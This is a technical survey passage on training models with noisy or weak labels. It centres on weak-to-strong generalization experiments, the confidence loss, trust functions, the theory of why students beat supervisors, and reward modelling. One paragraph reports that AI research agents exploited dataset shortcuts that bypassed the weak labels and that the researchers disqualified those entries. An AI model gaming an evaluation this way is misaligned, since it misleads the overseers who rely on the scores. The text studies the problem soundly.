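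Still, a model can improve by training on its own labels, and losing variety in those labels can do more harm than leaving some errors in. Wu and colleagues had CLIP label images and then tuned its prompt on those labels. Training on the most confident predictions raised average accuracy over eight datasets from 61.8% to 62.9%. Training on randomly chosen predictions, which were noisier but more varied, raised it to 63.8%. On a dataset of textures, selecting by confidence lowered accuracy from 42.3% to 37.5%, while random selection raised it to 44.8%.

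A stronger outside model is more likely to correct mistakes that the original model would repeat. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, studied how systems choose which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. They relabelled a standard training set with frontier language models and retrained three older systems without changing their design. The systems gained several F1 points on test sets that had not been relabelled. For their own test set, they used models only to select suspicious labels. Three lexicographers then reviewed each case, and a two-thirds majority decided it. This process changed 211 labels and removed 56 items that had no clear answer.

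Human review of flagged cases doesn't remove all bias, because reviewers see only the labels that the models flag. Chong and colleagues warn that cleaning a benchmark this way can favour models similar to the one used to clean it. An engineer can measure what the detector misses by checking a random sample of unflagged labels. In training data, comparing the share of labels flagged in each class can show whether cleaning would remove most of a rare class.

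## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels: the experiments

Cleaning labels is most reliable when a person can verify some of the corrections. But future AI systems may produce work that people can't judge reliably, such as millions of lines of complicated code, and people may still have to train those systems with their own labels, many of them wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied this problem in advance by having small language models label the training data for much larger ones.

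The labels of a small model (the weak supervisor) contain systematic errors, because it tends to fail on the same kinds of example. A large model (the student) trained on these labels could learn the task or learn to reproduce the supervisor's answers. Burns and colleagues call it weak-to-strong generalization when the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor.

### How the experiments measure success

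Each experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, and fine-tune a large pretrained model on these weak labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

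PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that labels 56.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The student was a linear probe on a vision transformer pretrained with DINO, a method that uses no labels. The probe reached 64.2% accuracy when trained on 40,000 of AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true labels. The PGR is (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or 41.5%.

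A student can have a higher performance gap recovered (PGR) and still be less accurate. A ResNet-50 pretrained in the same way reached only 60.7% accuracy with AlexNet's labels, but its PGR was 58% because its ceiling was just 63.7%.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on three kinds of task:

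- 22 language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, sentiment and common sense, which they converted to two-class tasks.
- Chess puzzles, where the model has to give the best move.
- Reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot responses a person preferred. The data came from the training of ChatGPT.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination of sizes, but the size of the gain depended on the task:

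| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student on PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 20% even for very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess | Near zero for the weakest supervisors, up to more than 40% for small gaps | Falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Little improvement |

In chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same pretrained model without fine-tuning on puzzles. Training on the weak labels had therefore harmed these students, even where they beat their supervisors.

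For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues improved on plain fine-tuning with a confidence loss, which mixes the student's own answers into its training targets:

L = (1 − α) · CE(student, weak label) + α · CE(student, own answer).

Here CE is the cross-entropy loss, and the student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% probability of being correct and the student gives it 90%. Plain fine-tuning pushes the student towards 30%. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 100%, or 82.5%, which is much closer to the student's original prediction.

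With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, whose own answers are less reliable, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. The method also relies on knowing how common each class is, because Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that half the examples in each batch rounded up.

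In chess, training a chain of models, each labelling data for the next larger one, worked better than going directly from the smallest to the largest. This helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. First training the student to predict the text of the responses, without using the preference labels, raised PGR in reward modelling by roughly 10 to 20 points.

### Overfitting to the supervisor

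BERT memorized random errors only after several epochs, but Burns and colleagues found that students could start to learn the supervisor's errors before seeing every example once. In reward modelling with a large gap between supervisor and student, accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. The student was learning which mistakes the supervisor makes rather than memorizing individual labels, which also changes its answers to new examples.

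Stopping training when performance on true labels peaked raised PGR by about 5 points in reward modelling. On the language tasks, it gave 15 points more than training to the end and 10 points more than using held-out weak labels to decide when to stop. Weak labels therefore captured only about a third of the 15-point gain. A noisy validation set hurt BERT much less on AG News, where the label errors were random. These comparisons slightly overstate the benefit of true labels, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be high partly by chance.

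In many cases, students also agreed with their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have been copying some of its errors. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of two-class examples and the student agrees with it on 80%. Even if the student matches every correct answer, it must also copy errors on 10% of the examples, a third of the supervisor's errors.

Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even without early stopping. This is surprising because larger models have more capacity to fit the errors. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data. The confidence loss reduced copying further, mainly on examples where the supervisor was wrong.

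Fine-tuning on weak labels also improved the student's features more than its answers showed. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on true labels reached 72% accuracy with the original model's features, while full fine-tuning on true labels reached 82%. The same kind of probe reached 78% with the features of a student first fine-tuned on weak labels, clearly more than the student achieved with its own output layer. An engineer with many weak labels and some verified ones could fine-tune on the weak labels and then train a probe on the verified ones, although the experiment doesn't show how few verified labels would be enough.

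Several methods that help with random errors failed here. Burns and colleagues tried the generalized cross-entropy loss, LoRA at several ranks, and training a probe before the whole network, and none improved on plain fine-tuning. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were. The researchers did not fully tune these methods, but the failures resemble the results on sellers' errors in AlleNoise, where robust losses recovered none of the lost accuracy.

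### Different errors at the same accuracy

To find out how much the pattern of the errors matters, Burns and colleagues varied it while keeping the number of wrong labels the same. They began with linear probes on SciQ, a set of science questions. They extracted features from a mid-sized GPT-4-family model and trained each supervisor on only the first k features, using 10,000 examples. A student with all the features can reproduce such a supervisor exactly by ignoring the others, so the errors are as easy to copy as possible. The students then learned from 13,000 further examples with one of three kinds of label:

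| Labels | Result |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's answers | The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor and copied many of its errors |
| True labels with random flips, as accurate as the supervisor's | The student was much more accurate than its labels |
| Answers of a supervisor with 300 features, plus random flips | The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips |

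Random flips averaged out because they had no consistent direction. In this case, *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) counts each label with independent errors as a fraction of a true label, so enough of them can replace true labels. This approach reaches its limit in the mixed case, where the student removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's systematic ones, so more labels from the same source would not have helped much further.

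Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned whole language models. For each dataset, they flipped as many true labels as the weak supervisor had got wrong, choosing which ones in five ways:

- at random
- the examples with the longest prompts
- the examples with the shortest prompts
- the examples on which the ceiling model was least confident
- the examples on which the ceiling model was most confidently right

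PGR varied widely across these versions and the supervisor's real labels, although all were equally accurate. With random flips, the student's accuracy often improved throughout training, because the student learned the task without learning the errors. With the supervisor's real labels, accuracy often improved at first and then fell as the student learned the errors. The student learned the errors much faster when the longest prompts had the wrong labels.

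Label errors that depend on prompt length are so harmful because a student can learn them along with the task. If the longest 30% of prompts in a two-class task all have the wrong label, a student can fit every label by solving the task and reversing its answer whenever the prompt is long. It would then be right on only 70% of new examples, the same as its labels. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what its student will learn. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves this for linear students.

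The most extreme test added the weak supervisor's label to every prompt, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match the supervisor's labels by copying the stated opinion. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 (±0.108) with the confidence loss. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but it helped little on average.

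### If a model can predict human judgements

The prompt experiment matters because future models may be very good at predicting what people will say. Pretraining does little to teach a large model how a much smaller model will answer a science question. But human text contains people's beliefs and common mistakes, so a model pretrained on it learns to predict many of those mistakes. If people then fine-tune the model on their own labels, it can fit those labels better by answering as a person would than by giving the true answer.

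Larger students in the 2023 experiments copied fewer errors, but this trend may not continue with human supervisors. A larger model could be better at both the task and predicting human labels, and the experiments don't show which improvement would affect its answers more. The prompt experiment exaggerates the danger of copied errors because a real model rarely knows every label in advance, while experiments with small models as supervisors probably understate it. Burns and colleagues suggested testing this with labels from young schoolchildren but did not do so.

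"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also warns that its models had probably read questions much like those in the language tasks, along with human answers, so prior knowledge may explain part of the gains. For the largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. Skills that no human has demonstrated, and that the models therefore could not have read about in this way, could be harder to bring out. The AlexNet experiment is partial evidence against this concern, because the DINO networks had seen no class labels in pretraining and their probes still beat AlexNet.

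### Replications on open models

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It trained both models with rank-8 LoRA for up to three epochs and used the supervisor's labels on validation data to decide when to stop training the student. On four of the 25 datasets, all the models were almost perfect, so there was no gap to measure. PGR was positive on the other 21. The basic effect therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's models or on full fine-tuning.

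EleutherAI's attempts to strengthen the effect mostly failed. The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was too uncertain to rule out chance (p = 0.135). The original experiments found a large gain, but with much larger gaps between supervisor and student, so the two results don't conflict. EleutherAI estimated from the original graphs that the confidence loss should have little effect at the model sizes in its own experiments.

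The team also trained probes to predict the weak labels from Llama's middle-layer features. They used the probes either to drop the 10% of examples where probe and label disagreed most or to replace the labels. Both methods did worse overall than plain fine-tuning, probably because the probes also learned the supervisor's systematic errors. The team also tried relabelling the data with the trained student and starting again, which they did twice, but saw no consistent gain.

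EleutherAI concluded that plain fine-tuning may already draw out nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks. If so, the outcome should depend heavily on pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using hundreds of Pythia and OLMo checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. Only students from later stages outperformed their supervisors. Success also correlated with how well a linear classifier could identify concepts from the model's features, which is consistent with the role of grouping in the image experiments above.

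### Filtering without losing the hard examples

A supervisor is usually most reliable on easy examples, so a filter that keeps only reliable labels also makes the training data easier. Shi, Cheng and colleagues studied this trade-off with mathematics problems in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025). They had the supervisor answer each question ten times and used the most common answer as the label. If eight of the ten answers agreed, the supervisor's confidence was 80%. They trained the student only on questions above a confidence threshold.

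A higher threshold gave cleaner labels, but beyond some point the students got worse. On the MATH dataset, strict filtering lowered the average difficulty of the questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale and cut the share on counting and probability from 10.8% to 4.3%. Burns and colleagues had seen a related problem in chess even with correct labels. Models fine-tuned only on easy puzzles did well on average but did no better on hard ones than before fine-tuning.

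Shi and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They had the first-stage student answer each discarded question ten times, added its confident answers to the training set, and trained a fresh copy of the large model on the combined data. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, with PGR in brackets.

| Supervisor and student | All weak labels | Filtered | Filtered, with discarded questions relabelled |
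|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | 75.2% (7%) | 80.3% (99%) | 81.5% (120%) |
| DeepSeek 7B and 67B | 62.4% (51%) | 71.1% (83%) | 72.9% (90%) |

The jump from 7% to 120% exaggerates the improvement because the gap between the Llama ceiling and the supervisor was small. The figures imply a gap of only 5.6 points of accuracy, so each point changed PGR by 18 points. For DeepSeek, the gap was 27 points. A PGR above 100% means the student beat the model trained on the reference solutions, so the "ceiling" isn't a true upper limit. Most of the improvement came from filtering, and relabelling added 1 to 2 points of accuracy.

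### Reading reliability from the supervisor's internal values

A supervisor can be confident and wrong, so Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, used its internal values instead of its confidence to judge its labels. They trained a small network, the trust function, to predict whether an answer was correct from the supervisor's last-layer values at the end of that answer. Training this network requires true labels, but they can come from a related dataset. For multiple-choice questions, they trained it on one benchmark, MMLU, and applied it to five others, where 98% of the labels it selected were correct.

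The experiments compared student models trained on randomly chosen weak labels, trusted weak labels or true labels, with the same number of labels in each case. The questions are multiple-choice, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Task and student | Supervisor | Before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
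| Questions, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| AIME, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

The "Before training" column shows a weakness of PGR. On the multiple-choice questions, OLMo2-13B would have a PGR of 81% before training and 83% after training on random weak labels, so almost all of the 83% reflects what the model could already do. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure progress from the untrained student towards the student trained on true labels. By that measure, random weak labels recovered 12% of the possible gain, and trusted weak labels recovered 96%.

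The trust function's benefit was large for OLMo2-13B on questions but only 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B on AIME, where random weak labels already gave most of the gain. On chess, OLMo2-13B scored 13 points lower when trained on trusted labels than on true labels, while Qwen3-14B scored 4 points higher.

A student trained on trusted labels can beat one trained on true labels because the trust function also determines which puzzles are in the training set. About 5% of the trusted chess labels differed from the reference moves. When the researchers replaced those labels with the reference moves, Qwen3-14B scored 43.6%, almost the same as before and well above the 39.9% from true labels on random puzzles. The trust function tended to select easier puzzles, but this can't explain the gain by itself, because randomly selected weak labels with the same mix of difficulty gave only 35.9%.

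The advantage grew when each student became the supervisor of the next larger one. A chain from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B reached 48.2% with trust functions and 39.1% without them. But the chess experiments used true labels from the same collection of puzzles to train the trust functions. Trust functions were also less reliable when applied to a different kind of task, for example when trained on multiple-choice questions and applied to chess. They are therefore most useful when people can verify answers to similar problems, and have been tested least when people cannot.

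### Research agents set to the problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 invent and test training methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The two models had to predict which of two chat responses people prefer, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered only about 10% of the gap. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

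Many of their methods combine familiar ways of handling label noise. The names below are descriptive.

| Method | How it uses the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Favours labels that agree with a probe of the student's internal values, then adjusts the student so that its choice stays the same when the two responses swap places | 0.93 |
| Noise model | Estimates how often the supervisor errs on each kind of example and combines this with the student's own prediction | 0.78 |
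| Fit to features | Keeps the half of the labels that best match the student's features | 0.75 |
| Confident labels first | Trains on the supervisor's most confident half, then on everything at a lower learning rate | 0.68 |
| Learnability | Softens the labels of examples whose loss falls little during training | 0.62 |

The noise model replaces the single transition matrix with error rates that depend on the example. Suppose the student gives response A an 80% chance of being the better one, but the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such examples, the probability that A is better is 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or 73%, so the method rejects the label. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the probability falls to 31% and the method keeps the label.

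The score of 0.97 probably overstates how well the best method would do on new data. The agents could have their predictions scored against the true labels as often as they liked, so they chose their methods partly by test score. People supervising a model on tasks they can't judge wouldn't have these scores. The agents also found shortcuts in the datasets that bypassed the weak labels, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

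Results on new tasks were mixed. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging code, where the best human-tuned result was about half as high. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the student's own initial predictions, which were much weaker for code.

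The researchers also tried the noise model on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with Anthropic's own preference data. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within random variation. Before fine-tuning, Sonnet 4's preferences between the two responses were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had measured these preferences only by asking for a one-word choice, and they suggest that letting the model reason first might give a stronger signal.

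## Why a student can outperform the model that labelled its data

The theory of random errors can't explain why a student can outperform its supervisor, the weak model that labelled its data. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) object in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a weak model's label is a fixed function of the input. Random errors usually leave the correct label the most common one among similar articles, but a weak model that mislabels a particular sports article as business will do so every time. The classifier that best fits the weak labels is the supervisor itself. Any gain must therefore come from something that keeps the student from fitting those labels, such as its features, the length of training or the amount of data.

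Lang and colleagues illustrate this with a crude rule for labelling IMDB film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if it occurs less often, and otherwise gives no label. The rule labels only 6% of reviews. They trained two linear classifiers on these labels, one using word counts and the other using frozen features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained text network. The table shows their accuracy on test reviews.

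| Reviews | Rule | Word counts | SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, labelled by the rule | 89.5 | 89.5 | 95.5 |
| Positive, labelled by the rule | 67.1 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Negative, no label | – | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Positive, no label | – | 0.0 | 74.9 |

The word-count classifier can match the rule perfectly by using only the two words, and its scores suggest that it did. It called all the other reviews negative. The SentenceBERT classifier reached 81.8% over all reviews, compared with 89.4% when trained on true labels.

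### Neighbours with correct labels

Lang and colleagues explain the difference through each example's neighbours, which for a review are its paraphrases. Suppose a labelling rule marks a negative review as positive when it calls a film "an incredible burden", but correctly marks a paraphrase with "a horrible burden" as negative. A student that gives both versions the same answer can't fit both labels. If mislabelled reviews have many correctly labelled neighbours, such a student can fit the wrong labels only by getting many of those neighbours wrong.

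The proof needs two conditions, which apply to each true class separately:

- **Robustness:** on most examples, the student gives the example and all its neighbours the same label. A more general version of the theorem requires agreement with only most neighbours.
- **Expansion:** take the correctly labelled examples that a possible student classifies correctly and robustly. If they make up a share s of all correctly labelled examples, and s is above a threshold q, their neighbours must include more than c · s of the mislabelled examples.

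Suppose the rule labels 100 negative reviews, 89 correctly and 11 wrongly, and c is 0.85. A robust student that gets all 89 right must also get at least 10 of the other 11 right, because at least 10 of them are neighbours of reviews it classifies correctly.

Theorem 4.1 turns this into a bound on the student's error. Let α be the share of wrong labels in the class (below one half), D the share of examples on which the student disagrees with the weak label, and ρ the share on which it isn't robust. The theorem requires q to be below ¾(1 − 2α). It also requires that the student disagree with the weak label, or fail to be robust, on at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the examples. Then

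true error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αρ/(1 − 2α).

With no expansion (c = 0) and perfect robustness, the bound is D + α, which holds for any classifier. When c exceeds ⅔, the middle term becomes negative, and the bound can fall below the supervisor's error.

To measure c, Lang and colleagues needed neighbours that the rule labels differently. They had one model paraphrase each review without either keyword, then GPT-4 rewrite a sentence to include the keyword that the original lacked. They trained the SentenceBERT classifier on five random subsets of the labelled reviews and used the smallest c, the worst D and the worst true error of the student from the five runs.

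| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rule's error (α) | 11% | 33% |
| Expansion (c) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Disagreement with the rule (D) | 12% | 29% |
| Bound from the formula above, with ρ = 0 | 9% | 37% |
| Tighter bound from the paper's appendix, with ρ = 0 | 5% | 37% |
| Student's true error | 4% | 35% |

The bounds correctly separate the class where the student was sure to improve on the rule from the one where it might not. However, they were calculated with ρ set to zero, which lowers them by assuming that the student was perfectly robust, and nobody measured whether it was. For negative reviews, the tighter bound stays below the rule's 11% until the student fails to be robust on about a quarter of the reviews. Five training runs also can't find the worst possible student, so the true c may be lower. The check used a classifier trained on true labels to confirm that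 the paraphrases kept their sentiment, so an engineer who has only weak labels couldn't repeat it.

### Errors that the student can't represent

Geometry gives a more exact explanation for squared error. The true function f, the supervisor g and the student s can be treated as points, where ‖a − b‖² is the average squared difference between the outputs of functions a and b. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) assumes that the functions available to the student form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Linear probes on frozen features satisfy this assumption. In the simplest case, f is in the set and training finds the function in the set that is closest to g.

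The supervisor's error then splits into

‖g − f‖² = ‖g − s‖² + ‖s − f‖² + 2⟨g − s, s − f⟩,

where ⟨a, b⟩ is the average product of two functions' outputs. To find the sign of the last term, move from s a small fraction t of the way towards f. The new point is still in the set, so it can't be closer to g than s is:

‖g − s‖² ≤ ‖g − s‖² + 2t⟨g − s, s − f⟩ + t²‖s − f‖².

Subtracting ‖g − s‖², dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero shows that ⟨g − s, s − f⟩ can't be negative. Hence

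‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖g − f‖² − ‖g − s‖².

The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least ‖g − s‖², the misfit between the two. For a linear probe, the available functions form a flat space, so s can also move directly away from f. The product must then be exactly zero, and the inequality becomes an equality, Pythagoras' theorem. In this case, if the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is 1.

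The result depends on f being available to the student. In Charikar and colleagues' simulations, the gain nearly equalled the misfit when the student had the better features. When they swapped the two models, the student did worse than its supervisor by nearly the amount of the misfit. The student also did worse when they gave it a deeper network than the supervisor but cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five with 250 each, because the simpler network learned better features from so little data. Disagreement with the supervisor therefore indicates an improvement only if the student's features suit the task.

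Li and Cai give the exact formula for a linear probe when f is not available. Let A be the error the student would have with true labels. Split the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent and a part it can't. Then

student's error = A + representable part,

and the student beats the supervisor only if the unrepresentable part is larger than A. In their example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but give student errors of 3 and 6. The formula produces these numbers if, for instance, A is 2 and the supervisors' error consists of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1. If the student filters out the larger part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it filters out the smaller part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, and it does worse than the labels it learned from.

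These results use squared error, but classifiers usually train with cross-entropy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the misfit result to cross-entropy for convex sets. For sets that aren't convex, they obtained a similar result for students that average the outputs of k models, with an extra error term that vanishes as k grows.

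### Choosing a supervisor without true labels

Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing among several weak models by picking the one with the lowest value of supervisor's error minus misfit. They tested this by having small transformers label data for a larger pretrained one that predicted properties of molecules. The rule picked the supervisor that produced the best student on two of three datasets, but calculating the supervisor's error requires true labels.

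Li and Cai proved that unlabelled data can't always replace them. In their construction, three independent coin flips u, z and v, each +1 or −1, describe every input. The student's features contain u and z but not v. The supervisors are

g₁ = 2u + z + v and g₂ = −2u + z − v,

so their students learn 2u + z and −2u + z. The true function is either u/2 + v or its negative. Working out the average squared errors gives:

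| | True function u/2 + v | True function −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

The inputs and the outputs of all four models are the same in both columns, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which column is correct, yet the columns call for opposite decisions. In each column, the best training labels are a weighted average with 5/8 from the more accurate supervisor and 3/8 from the other, which reduces the student's error to 2. Without true labels, the safest choice is an even mix, which gives an error of 2.25 in both columns.

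A modest number of true labels can be enough to choose the best mixture of m supervisors, because the engineer has to estimate the true function along at most m − 1 directions, however many features the student has.

### What early stopping adds

Even when a student can represent the supervisor's errors, stopping training early can keep it from learning many of them. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) studies students that train only an output layer on random features, with weights that start at zero. Such a student first learns the components of the supervisor's function that the student's features express most strongly. If training stops at the right time, the student has learned the components that make up the true function but very little of the others, which contain much of the supervisor's error.

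*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves a similar result for a student that learns its own features. It uses artificial images with three patches, two containing signals that indicate the class and one containing noise. Signals are either easy or hard, as a dog's face is easier to recognize than its tail. The supervisor is a linear convolutional network. A hard signal for a class can appear with either a plus or a minus sign, and a linear network can't treat both as evidence for the same class. The supervisor therefore does no better than chance on images with only hard signals but is nearly always right on the others.

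The student has two layers and can use separate filters for the two signs. It learns the hard signals from images that also contain an easy one, because the supervisor labels those correctly. Oh and colleagues proved that, with enough data, at some point in training the student predicts the true class of every training image, including the mislabelled ones, and makes almost no errors on new images.

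In the simulation, 40% of the images had only easy signals, 30% had only hard signals and 30% had both. The supervisor had to guess on the images with only hard signals, which should give it 85% accuracy, and it scored 85.1%. Trained on 20,000 images labelled by the supervisor, the student became almost perfect on new images while it still matched only about 85% of the supervisor's labels, roughly the share that were correct. Longer training raised its agreement with those labels but lowered its accuracy on new images.

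Oh and colleagues observed this decline but did not prove that it must happen. They suggest that the gradients shift as they do with random errors, so that the wrong labels on hard images come to dominate and the student starts to unlearn the hard signals.

### Success after fitting every label

Early stopping isn't always necessary. A model can fit all its training labels, wrong ones included, and still do well on new examples, which researchers call benign overfitting. In the setting of Oh and colleagues, this happens when the data are too scarce for signals to dominate training but not too scarce to learn from. Whether overfitting is benign depends on the ratio

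n · b² · h⁴ / (σ⁴ · d),

where n is the number of weakly labelled images, b the share with both kinds of signal, h the strength of the hard signals, σ the strength of the noise and d the number of dimensions. Above one constant, the student beats its supervisor. Below another, its error is at least 0.12 times the share of images with only hard signals. In the simulation, the ratio works out at about 0.5 for 75 images and 13.5 for 2,000. The student fitted all 75 labels without improving on the supervisor, but with 2,000 it did improve.

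A test on altered MNIST digits fits this picture less clearly. The student scored 1.4 points below the supervisor with 500 weakly labelled images, 2.4 above with 1,000 and 0.7 above with 2,500. Since the student's scores varied by 1 to 4 points between runs, the drop in its lead between 1,000 and 2,500 images could be due to chance.

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove a more extreme result, in which the student's accuracy can approach 100% even though its supervisor's approaches that of random guessing as the problem grows. The student is a linear classifier with far more features than examples, and it fits every weak label using the smallest possible weights. It could represent the supervisor's function exactly, so the geometric filter does not protect it from the supervisor's errors.

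This works because the true direction is much more prominent in the student's features than in the supervisor's. Each weak label contains only a trace of the truth, but the traces add up along this direction, while the student fits the errors with tiny weights on a huge number of other features. Those weights largely cancel out on new inputs. If λ is the strength of the true signal in the student's output relative to everything else, its accuracy is

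½ + arctan(λ)/π.

A ratio of 0.1 gives 53%, a ratio of 1 gives 75% and a ratio of 10 gives 97%.

The student needs enough weak labels to learn the signal, but with too many it can lose its advantage. Wu and Sahai expect it to imitate the supervisor once there are many more labels than features, because the labels then determine the supervisor's whole function. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found an upper limit on the useful number of labels even when student and supervisor are identical linear models and both are fully trained. With few examples, the student can recover only part of the supervisor's weights, and this part may contain more signal than error. For some kinds of data, the student outperforms the supervisor only in an intermediate range of dataset sizes. They cite distillation experiments by Busbridge and colleagues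 (2025) in which language models also lost their advantage over their teachers when trained on too many teacher-labelled examples.

### How far the theories fit real fine-tuning

Most of these proofs assume a linear student on frozen features, so they apply most directly to linear probes, such as those that Burns and colleagues trained on AlexNet's labels. Wu and Sahai argue that the proofs also cover full fine-tuning if the weights stay close to their pretrained values, since the network's output is then almost linear in the weight changes. But Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuning on weak labels improved the student's features, which can't happen in a theory that assumes the features are frozen. Oh and colleagues let the features change, as does *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), but both study two-layer networks. Oh and colleagues also start their student from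 random weights, whereas the gains in language models depended on pretraining. The theorem of Lang and colleagues covers any kind of student, but its conditions are hard to check.

The geometric account best matches the tests of different error patterns. When Burns and colleagues trained the supervisors on a subset of the student's features or wrote the supervisor's answer into the prompt, students hardly beat their supervisors. On the geometric account, this is because the student could easily represent the errors in both cases, so the misfit was small. The account also explains why random flips did much less harm, since no simple function of the features reproduces them.

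The theories of early stopping predict the rise and fall in accuracy on true labels. In reward modelling, the fall began within the first epoch, so repeated training on the same wrong labels can't explain it. The random-feature theory fits better, because its student learns the supervisor's remaining components even from unlimited new examples.

The effect of model size is harder to explain. On the language tasks, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. The geometric account predicts the opposite if a larger student can represent everything a smaller one can, because it can then also represent more of those errors. Wu and Sahai's model suggests that the true answer may be more prominent in a larger model's features, so that training finds it before the errors. Nobody has measured this in these models, and it doesn't explain why larger students recovered less of the gap in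 chess.

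## Random errors in human preference data

Developers train chatbots partly on preference pairs. To make a pair, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one as chosen and the other as rejected. A wrong label, called a flip, marks the worse response as chosen. But two people can disagree about which response is better without either being wrong. Such disagreement is less common when people label news articles by topic.

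### From comparisons to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every response a hidden score called its reward, r. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

p = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%.

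A reward model is a language model that outputs such a score. For each pair, training minimizes

L(chosen, rejected) = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

which is the cross-entropy loss for a two-class task. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to produce responses with high rewards. A penalty of strength β keeps it close to a fixed reference model, usually the chatbot as it was before this stage.

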